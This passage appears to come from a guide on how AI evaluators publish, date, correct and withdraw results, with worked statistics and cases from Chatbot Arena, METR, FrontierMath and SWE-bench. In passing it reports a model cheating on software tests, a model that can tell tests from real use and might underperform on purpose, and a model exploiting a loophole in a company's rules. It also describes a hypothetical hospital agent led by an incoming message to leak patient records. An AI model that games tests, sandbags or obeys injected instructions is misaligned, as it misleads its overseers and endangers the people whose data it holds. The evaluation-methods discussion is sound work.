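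The problem grows when many evaluators withhold results. tairc argues in *The Case for Publishing Negative Evaluation Results* that apparent agreement among studies may partly reflect what researchers and vendors chose to show, and that this distorts what public bodies buy. Publishing biased results can also distort the record. For example, five experiments that all lost the keenest AI users would agree with each other and still be wrong. This is a good reason to label the bias and leave such results out of averages, but not to withhold them.

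Publication also lets other people analyse the data further. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed METR's figures and found speedups of 5% to 25% depending on the context. Its overall estimate was 20%, using assumptions that deliberately leaned towards high speedups. The estimate depends heavily on those assumptions, so it doesn't correct METR's result, but it gives some idea of how much the missing people and tasks could matter.

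But later work reaches fewer people than the original claim. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026) recalls the first study being "all over the place" but mentions only just discovering the February update. Evaluators shouldn't publish a bad number expecting someone to fix it later.

Upcoming decisions are also a reason to publish, because employers will buy AI tools this spring whether or not anyone has good data. But some results, like those of the quick test described earlier, are too weak to improve a decision, and a deadline doesn't justify rushing to publish them.

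The most common argument against publishing is that people remember the number and forget the caveats. The posts about an 18% boost support it, but coverage of GPT-5.6 Sol kept the caveats. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* described the figures as barely usable. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compared the test to a scale that shows 130 pounds when you stand on it barefoot and over 3,000 when you wear boots. A month later, eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) still had the main caveat in its headline. Perhaps this happened because three contradictory numbers are harder to quote than one. A few articles aren't proof, but they suggest that evaluators have some control over what people remember.

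False reassurance is a more serious danger in safety testing, where a manager may cancel a better test because a flawed one found no bad behaviour. Evaluators can write "this test could not have detected the problem" and avoid the word "passed", but a manager under pressure to launch may not read the caveat. When that is a risk, evaluators should leave the number out.

Publishing a flawed figure can also cause anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one has seen, even after learning that it is unreliable. Someone who has read "11.3 hours" may later find an estimate of 100 hours implausible without knowing why, and a caveat may do little to prevent this. But withholding the figure doesn't prevent anchoring either, because people who never see it are already anchored to an older one, such as the 19% slowdown.

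Publishing a flawed or incomplete result therefore seems the better default, though how to publish it should depend on what is wrong or missing. Evaluators should be more reluctant to publish a doubtful number when it is reassuring, because people are less likely to check good news.

### Misleading by omission

A report can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose a developer tests its safeguards against five kinds of attack and describes only the three that failed. Readers will conclude that attacks on the model fail. They would change their minds if they knew about the other two, so the omission has misled them, whether or not anyone intended it. (It could also be a legal risk under California's SB 53 if the claim concerns catastrophic risk.)

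The best-known dispute about selective reporting concerns Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena. Visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer, and the site uses the votes to score and rank the models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some developers could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the month before it released Llama 4. Google had 10 between January and March 2025, and the researchers saw none from academic laboratories.

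Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies and has its own models on the site. They disclose this, and much of their argument is arithmetic that anyone can check.

### The best of ten

Suppose a developer tests 10 equally good versions of a model, and each score has a standard error of 2 points. Some versions will score too high by chance and others too low, and the developer publishes the highest score.

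The typical size of the error follows from a short calculation. Let p be the chance that one version scores below some level. All 10 score below it with probability p¹⁰, so the best score has an even chance of being below the level when:

p¹⁰ = 0.5, so p = 0.933

On a normal curve, 93.3% of results lie below a point 1.5 standard errors above the mean. The best of the 10 versions will therefore typically score 1.5 × 2 = 3 points too high. The average error is slightly larger, at 3.1 points. With 27 independent versions, it would be about 4 points.

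If a developer publishes only the best of 10 scores, an ordinary 95% confidence interval around it contains the true score only about 78% of the time (0.975¹⁰), because the interval is calculated without the other nine.

The developer can remove this error by testing the chosen version again on new items and publishing only the second score. Otherwise it should publish all 10 scores. The same goes for repeated runs of one model. A developer may mention its best run if it also gives the number of runs and their average, but the headline should give the average.

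Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. If the published margins of roughly 21 points are 95% intervals, a developer who always published the better of two such copies would gain about 6 points on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

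### Arena's reply and what has changed

Arena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could test as many versions as the site had room for. This doesn't fully answer the complaint, because a small laboratory that hadn't heard of the policy couldn't have used it. But the researchers only inferred that other providers didn't know about the policy from how few had used it.

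Arena made a stronger point about the size of the effect. The paper includes a simulation in which privately testing 10 versions raised the best score by about 100 points, according to one passage, while another passage gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 versions. Arena pointed out that such figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes came in. Even 11 points could move a model up a few places, since four models were within 17 points of each other.

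Arena objected that the difference between the identical copies' scores is ordinary noise, because their intervals overlap. That is correct, and the researchers' point was that a developer who can choose which score to publish can use this noise to get a higher rank.

Arena also argued that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is a fair defence if the versions really differ and the developer releases the one it tested, because users then get a better model. For the leaderboard, Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 that it had customised to please human voters. The site's operators wrote that Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later admitted that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's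 *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

The site has adopted some of what the paper asked for in its five recommendations. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025 marks a score based on votes from before the model's release as preliminary until there are enough new votes. The policy also introduced a public list of retired models. At that time the site still showed high-scoring models to voters more often. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, each model typically has the same chance of appearing, though new and leading models may still appear more often. Developers who offer a model on the site before its official release must confirm in writing that it is the one they will release.

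Arena has not accepted the most important recommendation, which was to publish every private score permanently. Developers may still test several unreleased versions, see the results privately and withdraw them. Arena sets no fixed limit on the number of versions, although the researchers had suggested three at a time. Votes collected after release reduce the error, but how much depends on how the earlier votes are treated. If a score combines 1,000 votes from before release with 2,000 from after it, all weighted equally, a third of the original error remains.

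In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate how many undisclosed versions a developer could have tried before luck might explain its published lead. The number depends on how similar the versions are. Versions of one model tend to miss the same questions, so their scores rise and fall together, and picking the highest score benefits less from luck. In the cases they work through, 27 related versions call for the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

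They also audited the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their scores on fixed benchmarks. Of 394 claims that a model was better than the one ranked just below it, 391 lacked statistical support even assuming that no developer had picked the best of several versions. One of the other three, the claim for third place, lost its support if the developer had tried three or more versions. Readers should therefore ignore most one-place differences and consider the possibility of hidden versions only when a lead looks convincing.

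### A decision procedure

Evaluators who find a fault in a result can work through these steps:

1. Write down the decision the result should inform, its date, and the limit or claim that matters.
2. Name the fault and find out which runs or items it affected.
3. Calculate the result twice, with the most and the least favourable assumptions about the affected part.
4. If both calculations lead to the same conclusion, publish the result with the range.
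5. If they don't, repair as much of the affected part as the time allows and calculate again.
6. If the conclusion is still open, publish the method, the failure and the range without a headline number, or send them only to those who must decide. Don't call the result a pass.
7. Check that the choice would be the same if the result had pointed the other way.

Suppose a hospital will decide on 15 June whether an AI agent may send e-mails without staff approval. Evaluators run 1,000 simulated sessions, each with an incoming message that tells the agent to forward a patient's record to an outsider. The hospital has decided in advance to refuse permission if the agent leaks a record in 2% or more of the sessions. An AI grader reads the log of each session.

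The software reports leaks in 8 of 1,000 sessions, or 0.8%. On 10 June the evaluators discover that the grader gave no mark for 200 of the sessions because their logs were too long, and that the software counted these sessions as "no leak".

The leak rate is 0.8% if none of the 200 sessions contained a leak and 20.8% if all of them did. The hospital's limit lies between the two, so the evaluators can't draw a conclusion yet. The grader failed on the longest sessions, in which the agent probably sent more e-mails and had more chances to leak something. Leaving out those sessions would give 8 leaks in 800, or 1.0%, which is well below the hospital's limit but probably too low an estimate.

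Reading a log takes half an hour. The evaluators don't have 100 hours, so they pick 50 of the 200 logs at random and find leaks in 9, or 18%. The new estimate is:

(8 + 0.18 × 200)/1,000 = 4.4%

The Wilson interval for 9 out of 50 is 9.8% to 30.8%, which puts the overall rate between about 2.8% and 7.0%. Chance variation in the other 800 sessions would widen the second range only slightly.

They also need to check the marks the grader did give, because it can err in both directions. When Arena revised one of its measures in October 2026, its *Leaderboard Changelog* disclosed that the old rules had flagged some correct commands as failures and missed some real errors. The evaluators confirm all 8 leaks the grader reported. They have no time to check its "no leak" marks, but any leak it missed would only raise the estimate.

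The conclusion is now clear enough to publish with a number:

> The agent leaked a patient's record in an estimated 4.4% of simulated sessions (95% interval about 2.8% to 7.0%), above the hospital's limit of 2%. Our grader failed on 200 of the 1,000 sessions, and our software wrongly counted these as safe, which gave a rate of 0.8%. We read 50 of the 200 logs ourselves and found 9 leaks. We did not check the sessions the grader marked as safe, so the true rate may be higher.

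For the last step, the evaluators can imagine that the software had counted the 200 sessions as leaks instead. They would have checked the logs immediately if the leak rate had been 20.8%, so they should look just as hard for errors when it is 0.8%.

Even if they had found no leaks in the 50 logs, they couldn't have reported a pass, because the rate in the 200 long sessions could still have been as high as about 6%. That would mean 12 more leaks and an overall rate of 2.0%, right at the limit. The right advice on 15 June would have been to keep staff approval until someone had read the other 150 logs.

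## Date the result, correct it and withdraw it

The hospital's evaluators found their mistake five days before the decision. Other mistakes are discovered only after people have quoted the published figure. Correct results also go out of date, because developers keep changing their models. Both problems are easier to handle if the report includes the right dates from the start.

### Five dates

The insurer's report should give five dates. Any one of them can mislead without the others:

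| Date | Insurer's entry | What goes wrong if it stands alone |
|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | Build 3.0.4, 2 February | Readers can't tell when anyone tested the build, or on how recent a set of letters. |
| Test run | 8–12 February | The supplier may have changed the tool that week without changing its name. |
| Data cut-off (the date of the newest test material) | 31 December | Readers know the age of the letters but not of the tool. |
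| Publication | 20 February | Readers assume that the insurer tested whatever the supplier was selling that day. |
| Last revision | 6 March | An old test looks new. |

METR's time horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, first came out in March 2025. Its abstract now gives a figure of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, which METR added to its results page only on 16 April. METR must have revised the paper later, so a reader who knows only the original date will think the figure is older than it is.

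Publication can also come weeks after the test. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a time horizon because it has to repeat broken runs and have people check for cheating. It also waits until the model is public. It tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added the result to its results page on 8 May. After that update, the page still had no estimates for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Each result on a page needs its own date, because the date of the last revision applies only to what changed that day.

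### The snapshot and the released model

METR lists its Mythos result under "Claude Mythos Preview (early)", so readers can tell that the model they can use may be different. The developer may have trained it further, added filters or changed its standing instructions.

The best solution is to test a random part of the items again after release. An evaluator who ran 500 items on the snapshot could run 100 of them on the released model and compare the two item by item. If there is no time for this, the report can still state what is known:

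> We tested a snapshot from 3 March. The developer trained the model for three more weeks and added a filter for cyber requests. We have not tested the released version, which may be more capable than the snapshot.

Even a released model can behave differently depending on how people access it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that staff had to enter the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website to test GPT-5.2 Pro, because the model kept timing out in Epoch AI's own software. They had tested the earlier GPT-5 Pro both ways. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, it scored 13% each time but didn't solve all the same problems.

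Results from the first days after a model's release need particular care. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, connection errors affected 8 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch generally had to mark these as wrong, and the model scored 2%. If Grok 4 had solved all eight, it would have scored 19%. Epoch published the number of errors beside the score in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, so readers could see how provisional the score was.

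### What makes a result out of date

Evaluators can't know when a result will go out of date, but they can usually name the changes that would cause it, most obviously a new version of the model.

New tools and better elicitation mainly make low scores outdated, since they can't undo a model's past successes. A model that failed a test may pass it as soon as someone writes a better prompt, even if the developer has changed nothing. Results suggesting that a model lacks a dangerous ability therefore need checking more often than results suggesting that it has one.

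Changing a product's safeguards affects results from tests of the whole product. If a developer replaces its cyber filter, an old test of how often attackers get past the filter is out of date, but a capability score from a version without filters is still valid.

Evaluators sometimes have to change their own settings. In November 2025 Epoch noticed that models were increasingly running out of tokens on FrontierMath, so it raised the limit tenfold. It gave the benchmark a new version number, 1.1.0, and retested a selection of recent strong models.

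The insurer could write:

> This result applies to build 3.0.4 with document search switched on. Please treat it as out of date if the supplier changes the model, the search or the filters, or if we reword our policies. We will review it by 31 August in any case.

The August date is a guess, but it means that someone will check even if the supplier never announces a change.

### FrontierMath Tier 4 over fourteen months

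FrontierMath's Tier 4 consists of research-level problems that can take a specialist days. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reports that the best model in July 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 6.3%. That is 3 of the 48 private problems, though the news outlet QbitAI later gave the best score at launch as about 5%. Later models raised the record to 13%, 19% and 31%, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI. A report from the summer of 2025 that called research mathematics out of reach for AI would have been well supported at the time, but badly wrong about the models available fourteen months later.

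The first and last scores are not strictly comparable, because in June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7, which cut the private set from 48 problems to 41. Readers can still work out how much these changes could have contributed to the difference between the scores.

GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 old problems, or 38%. If all the faulty problems were in the private set and the model had solved none of them, removing seven would raise its score to 18/41, or 44%. If it also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would get 30/41, or 73%. On these assumptions, the correction could nearly double the score without any change to the model.

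The same calculation gives o4-mini at most 15/41, or 37%. Even that upper bound, which is very generous for a weak model, is about 60 points below Astra's score. So most of the rise since launch came from better models and better ways of running them, including the larger token limit.

The comparison is much less clear over a shorter period. When Epoch released the corrected set, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on it, 50 points above GPT-5.4 Pro's result on the original set. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog and therefore a weak source, reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on the original set and 72.5% on the corrected one. If that is right, most of the 50 points came from correcting the test.

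Anyone who quotes a FrontierMath score should therefore give the version. The opening of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on "FrontierMath Tier 4" without giving the version, and a reader who remembers a score of 38% could easily credit the whole difference to the model.

### How Epoch corrected FrontierMath

Epoch AI once estimated, from second reviews of a random sample, that about 1 in 20 FrontierMath problems contained errors. In 2026 it reviewed the problems again with the help of AI, and on 11 May it posted a warning on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after human review.

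The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch had corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total. The human reviewers had probably missed many small errors in the first round, so when a benchmark's developers estimate their own error rate from a sample, the estimate may be too low.

The May warning was useful even though Epoch had no new scores, because for a month readers knew not to put much weight on the old ones. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists how many problems changed in each part of the benchmark and links to the old page, which remains online labelled "v1, old". Readers can check an old quotation there without mistaking the old result for a current one.

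Epoch AI's announcement in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) was less careful. It explains that scores rose across the board while the ranking stayed similar, but its summary of the new version claims that "it shows a significant increase in AI math capabilities". Fable 5 was a new and stronger model, but the older models had not improved at mathematics. Their scores rose on 12 June because their earlier scores had been too low.

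Epoch had handled a smaller correction efficiently in January, after finding faults in two Tier 4 problems. For the first, the grader was wrong, so Epoch regraded the models' stored answers. The second problem was itself wrong, which made the old answers useless, so Epoch gave the corrected version to every model that had scored above 10%. Evaluators who keep the full outputs can often fix a grading error in an afternoon, without paying for another run or needing access to a model that the developer has since retired.

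### How METR corrected its time horizons

METR's mistake was in the statistics. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to t, the time a task takes a person:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR meant to choose the values that best fit the results, but its software also penalised large values of β, a common technique called regularisation, which made every curve too shallow.

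To see why that matters, rearrange the formula for a success rate of 80%:

h = (task length at 80% success) × 4^(1/β)

Suppose a strong model succeeds 80% of the time on two-hour tasks, and the test has few tasks long enough to show where it starts to fail. If β is 1, its 50% horizon is 8 hours. If the penalty pushes β down to 0.8, the horizon becomes 11.3 hours, although the model has done nothing more. (This is simplified, because the penalty also shifted the point where success reaches 80%.)

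METR fixed the mistake on 3 March 2026. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the fix cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, now has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. But the mistake had tended to make weak models' 50% horizons too short, and it had made 80% horizons too short in general. A notice that mentioned only a cut would therefore have misled anyone who used the 80% figures.

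METR's log entry for that day reads "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements", without the direction or size of the change. METR also posted about the correction on X (the post is linked in METR's *Progress Report*, 2026), but it published the full explanation, with a chart of old and new values for every model, 17 days later. Adding "recent 50% horizons fall by up to 20%" to the log would have helped readers who don't use X.

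Since one mistake suggests there may be others, METR researcher Alexander Barry then tried many other ways of doing the analysis. More evaluators should do the same. Some of the alternatives changed the estimates more than the mistake had. Leaving out the tasks that METR has published, for example, cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

METR kept the published tasks in its main estimate. This is a reasonable choice, and Anthropic had told METR that it did not train on them. Evaluators should correct mistakes, but report the effect of using other reasonable methods as uncertainty. If they revised the headline figure every time they preferred another method, readers couldn't tell whether a revision corrected a mistake or reflected a new preference.

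### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, marks an answer by running tests on the repaired code. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped treating it as a useful measure of coding ability after auditing it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

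OpenAI's audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and there may be more among those it didn't check. The 59% figure applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because they looked suspicious.

These faults push scores in opposite directions. The faulty tests could lower a good programmer's score by up to 16 points, but a model that has memorized the published solution could pass them without being able to program well. Nobody knows how much each model has memorized, so no formula can correct an old score. METR could recalculate its estimates and Epoch could repair its problems, but repairing the tests here would not remove the contamination.

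In March METR reported that the software's maintainers would reject about half of the recent AI solutions that pass the tests. Anyone who had described the scores as the share of repairs ready for use should correct that description, though this finding doesn't make the scores themselves wrong.

OpenAI had recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing that benchmark too. Developers who had followed the advice then had to explain why they had changed benchmarks twice in one year. An evaluator who recommends a replacement should first audit at least a sample of it, or say that nobody has audited it.

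### Rules for a correction

Suppose that in March the insurer discovers that its graders marked 15 letters about water damage against last year's policy. When they mark these letters again, nine drafts that had counted as wrong turn out to be right, and two that had counted as right turn out to be wrong. The insurer could publish this:

> **Version 1.1, 6 March.** We marked 15 of the 500 letters against an old policy. The tool's corrected score is 79.4% (397 letters; 95% confidence interval 75.6% to 82.7%), up from the 78% (390 letters) we previously reported. Our staff answered some of the same letters, and their score rises from 85% to 86.5%. The tool is still below our minimum of 85%, so our decision has not changed. Version 1.0 remains available. We have written to the supplier and to the two firms that asked us for the report.

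The version number lets people cite exactly what they read. In December 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 289 minutes. A month later, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the estimate to 320 minutes, using a larger set of tasks, and the March correction followed. "METR's estimate for Opus 4.5" could therefore mean any of the three. METR's January table also lists 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under the old version, although the original report gave 162, with no explanation for the difference in the table.

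A change log should record the date, cause, direction and size of each change, and whether the conclusion still holds. It should include small changes, because readers can't judge whether a change was small if they don't know about it.

Old values should remain visible beside the new ones. In its January post, METR showed both for seven models, half of the models it had remeasured. The estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Readers who saw only the new values would not have known how strongly the estimates depend on the choice of tasks.

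Evaluators also need to recalculate every comparison that used the old figure. The insurer's staff had answered some of the same letters, so their score changed too. METR recalculated how fast time horizons were growing and found that since 2023 they had doubled every 131 days, not every 165. It could remeasure only 14 of the original 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. To calculate the trend since 2019, it had to combine new estimates with old ones for the earliest models, and it disclosed this. It also ran several models in both its old and new testing software and found that the software accounted for little of the change.

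Finally, evaluators should tell the people who relied on the figure. They can't reach everyone, but they usually know who paid for the work, whose model they tested and who republishes their data. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures directly from METR. Even METR's January post still shows the values from before the March correction, so a reader who finds it through a search may copy outdated numbers. A one-line notice at the top of the post would warn them.

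Other copies are beyond the evaluator's control. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR employee drew on the estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to raise her end-of-year forecast from 24 hours to more than 100. The Effective Altruism Forum republished the post with a note that the author might not see comments there, so a reader who spotted an outdated figure in that copy might be unable to get it changed. A 20% correction would hardly matter in this case, because she didn't take the exact number literally and its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. People who base a precise calculation on an estimate have more reason to check for corrections themselves.

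### Correct, supersede or withdraw?

Evaluators should correct a result when they made a mistake and can work out the right value, as with METR's curves and the insurer's 15 letters. If the mistake changes the conclusion, they should put the notice at the top of the report and in the title, not just in the change log.

Evaluators should mark a result as superseded when it was sound but something newer has replaced it, such as a test of the next version or a better set of tasks. The old result remains a valid record, and researchers who study trends will need it. A short note with a link is enough, such as "Superseded by our test of version 4, 12 June". Calling this a correction would wrongly suggest that the first test was faulty.

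Withdrawal is for results that nobody should use for their original purpose and that the evaluators can't repair. The test may have measured the wrong thing, the records may be missing, or two faults of unknown size may bias the score in opposite directions, as with SWE-bench Verified. The page should stay online with the old figure, the date and the reason. If it disappears, people will keep quoting the figure from memory or copies, and anyone who looks for the source will find no warning.

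A withdrawal can also be temporary. Suppose the hospital's evaluators had already published their rate of 0.8% when they discovered the software's mistake. They would need several days to read the logs, and in that time the hospital might let the agent send e-mails without approval. They should withdraw the figure the same day:

> **We withdrew our leak rate of 0.8% on 10 June.** It is too low because our software counted 200 unmarked sessions as safe. We ask readers not to use it to decide whether the agent may send e-mails without approval. We will publish a new estimate by 14 June.

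If the mistake had made the agent look more dangerous than it was, the hospital would only have required staff approval for a few days longer than necessary, and the evaluators could have waited for the corrected rate.

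## Judge a finished report

Most readers first see an evaluation report after the evaluation is finished. They can't rerun the test or read the model's answers, and a model report may be hundreds of pages long. They can still learn a lot about how far to trust a report by reading it in a sensible order and then checking for what is missing.

### An order of reading

| Find | Sign of trouble | Question for the evaluators |
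|---|---|---|
| The claim | The summary goes further than the results. | Which result supports this sentence? |
| The decision | Nobody was going to act on the result, or they would have acted the same way whatever it was. | What result would have changed your decision? |
| The setup | There is a model name but no version, harness or safeguards. | How did the model you tested differ from the one people can use? |
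| The interval | The score has no range, or a range of unknown meaning. | How far might the score move with other items, another run or another prompt? |
| The limits | The caveats would fit any report. | Which way does each fault push the result, and does the conclusion survive? |
| The dates | Only the publication date appears. | When did you run the test, and what has changed since? |
| The interests | There is nothing about payment or approval. | Who could have changed or blocked this text? |
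| What is missing | The evaluators name tests without giving results, or drop a test they used last time. | What else did you run? |

This order saves time. If the claim is about another question, the reader can stop at the first row.

The last row is the hardest to check, because readers can't tell from the report alone what it leaves out. It helps to compare the report with other documents, such as the developer's previous model report, safety framework and launch announcement. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz compared two accounts of a test in which the model found a way around a company's rules to help a customer. Anthropic's model card described this as exploiting a loophole, while its launch post praised it as creative problem solving. Someone who read only one of them would have missed the other interpretation.

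A gap in a report doesn't prove anything is wrong. Readers can fill it with the least favourable plausible value, as the hospital's evaluators did with their 200 unmarked sessions, and see whether the conclusion changes. If it doesn't, the gap isn't worth asking the evaluators about.

### What surveys of real reports found

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti applied STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, to three model reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two reviewers usually marked each test independently, though only one made the first assessment of the Gemini report. All three then met to settle disagreements, by a vote if necessary. They sent their marks to the companies and considered any objections before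 finishing.

OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of the 22 that applied to a set of long questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. Developers could improve a lot just by copying each other, because at least one of the three fully or partly met 16 of STREAM's 23 criteria (counting alternatives as one).

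None of the developers met the other seven. They gave no example questions, no full account of elicitation, and no concrete statement of what evidence would have changed their conclusions. Anthropic published a threshold for each test, but readers also needed to know how it would combine the results if the model passed some thresholds and missed others.

Missing details can hide a real change in ability. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which looks like no progress. It had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio later tested both models on the harder version it recommends, in which the model must pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio published that recommendation after the o3 report, so OpenAI couldn't have followed it, but a note about the easier format would have warned readers.

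Google DeepMind had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When the researchers added human experts' scores, Gemini was ahead of them on three tests and roughly level on the other three. The researchers disclose that their comparison is also flawed, because the experts answered a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did.

All three researchers helped to write STREAM, so they were marking reports against their own idea of a good one. They chose unusually detailed reports, and a typical model report at the time was probably worse. STREAM didn't exist when the developers wrote these reports, so the marks can't show whether it has since changed how developers report.

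Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, covered far more results in much less depth. Their software collects published scores for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and adds four signals:

- Reproducibility: does the record include the basic settings that someone would need to repeat the test?
- Completeness: how many of 28 items of documentation does the record for the benchmark contain?
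- Provenance: did the developer or somebody else report the score, and what known risks does the benchmark carry?
- Comparability: do scores for the same model and test differ by more than 5% between setups or between organisations?

At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. In 180 cases where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' records contained none of these settings and the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so readers could not compare it with anyone else's.

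The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation, mostly because the software takes much of it from automatically generated cards, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have one. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a card were 93% complete and the rest 11%. A benchmark's original paper may well contain what the record lacks.

Another headline figure is that scores diverged in 51.9% of cases, but it applies to 181 groups of results in which several organisations had scored the same metric. Among all pairs of model and benchmark with more than one reporter, scores diverged in 7.2%. Some of the differences may come from wrongly matched names. In hand-checked samples, the software identified 98.3% of models correctly but only 77.4% of benchmarks.

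The paper is a good one to practise checking on. Reuel and colleagues report 10 interviews in the abstract and in the section on the interviews' limitations, but 12 in the introduction. The correct number is probably 12, because an appendix lists 12 people with their roles and regions. They also give the number of results as 101,843 in the abstract and 101,955 in the body, a difference of about 0.1%. Neither slip affects the findings, but a reader who notices one has a reason to check the more important figures.

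*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) is a separate project with a confusingly similar name. The researchers reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting, then tried to fill in a short summary card for each of three models from public documents. For OLMo 2, an open model, they often had to look up other papers to learn how the developer had calculated a score. Its safety result was a single average over six datasets, which could hide a bad result on any one of them. The developer of Qwen3-4B-Base said it had trained the model in 119 languages but didn't make clear which ones it had tested, and the researchers found no safety evaluations for that model. For Gemini Flash 2.0, Google mentioned a review by its safety committee but gave no concrete findings. The researchers found no structured way to dispute a published result for any of the three models.

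The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score AI companies' openness out of 100, averaged about 40 in December 2025, down from 58 in 2024. The fall doesn't show that evaluation reports got worse, because the index changed its criteria and added companies between the two editions, and many of its criteria concern other matters, such as training data and computing.

### Anthropic on Claude Opus 5.5 and weapons

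Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 with a system card on 22 September 2026. In the executive summary, Anthropic treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, which concern making known chemical and biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which concern making new ones. It released the model with the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

The claim and the decision are easy to find and fit together. "Treats" is a good word, because Anthropic is adding protection without waiting for proof, as it did with Claude Opus 4. The conclusion about CB-2 is the reassuring one, so readers should spend most of their time on it.

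Anthropic gives two reasons for its conclusion about CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 across the tests, and it didn't improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. The second reason is more useful because it suggests what would change Anthropic's conclusion. Readers can check the detailed section on chemical and biological risks to see how many weaknesses there were, whether Opus 5.5 overcame any of the others, and on which tests it did better than Mythos 5.1 and by how much.

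The comparison can't be more certain than the judgement about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had made three weeks earlier with some uncertainty. In July, Anthropic had made a similar argument that Claude Opus 5 was no riskier than Mythos 5. Small differences can add up over a chain of such comparisons. If every new model scored 3 points more than the one before, five releases would add 15 points without any step looking large. A developer can guard against this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the scores of human experts.

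The objection to the Opus 4.8 card's comparison with Mythos applies here too. Evaluation awareness is another concern. Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use even when it didn't say so. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that this wasn't distorting the results much yet, but he expected later models to get better at spotting tests and to mention it less. Readers of the Opus 5.5 card should therefore look for evidence that the model's remaining weaknesses are real and not deliberate underperformance.

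Readers should also check the threshold itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on an updated threshold for novel weapons. Knowing that Opus 5.5 also falls below the old threshold would reassure readers.

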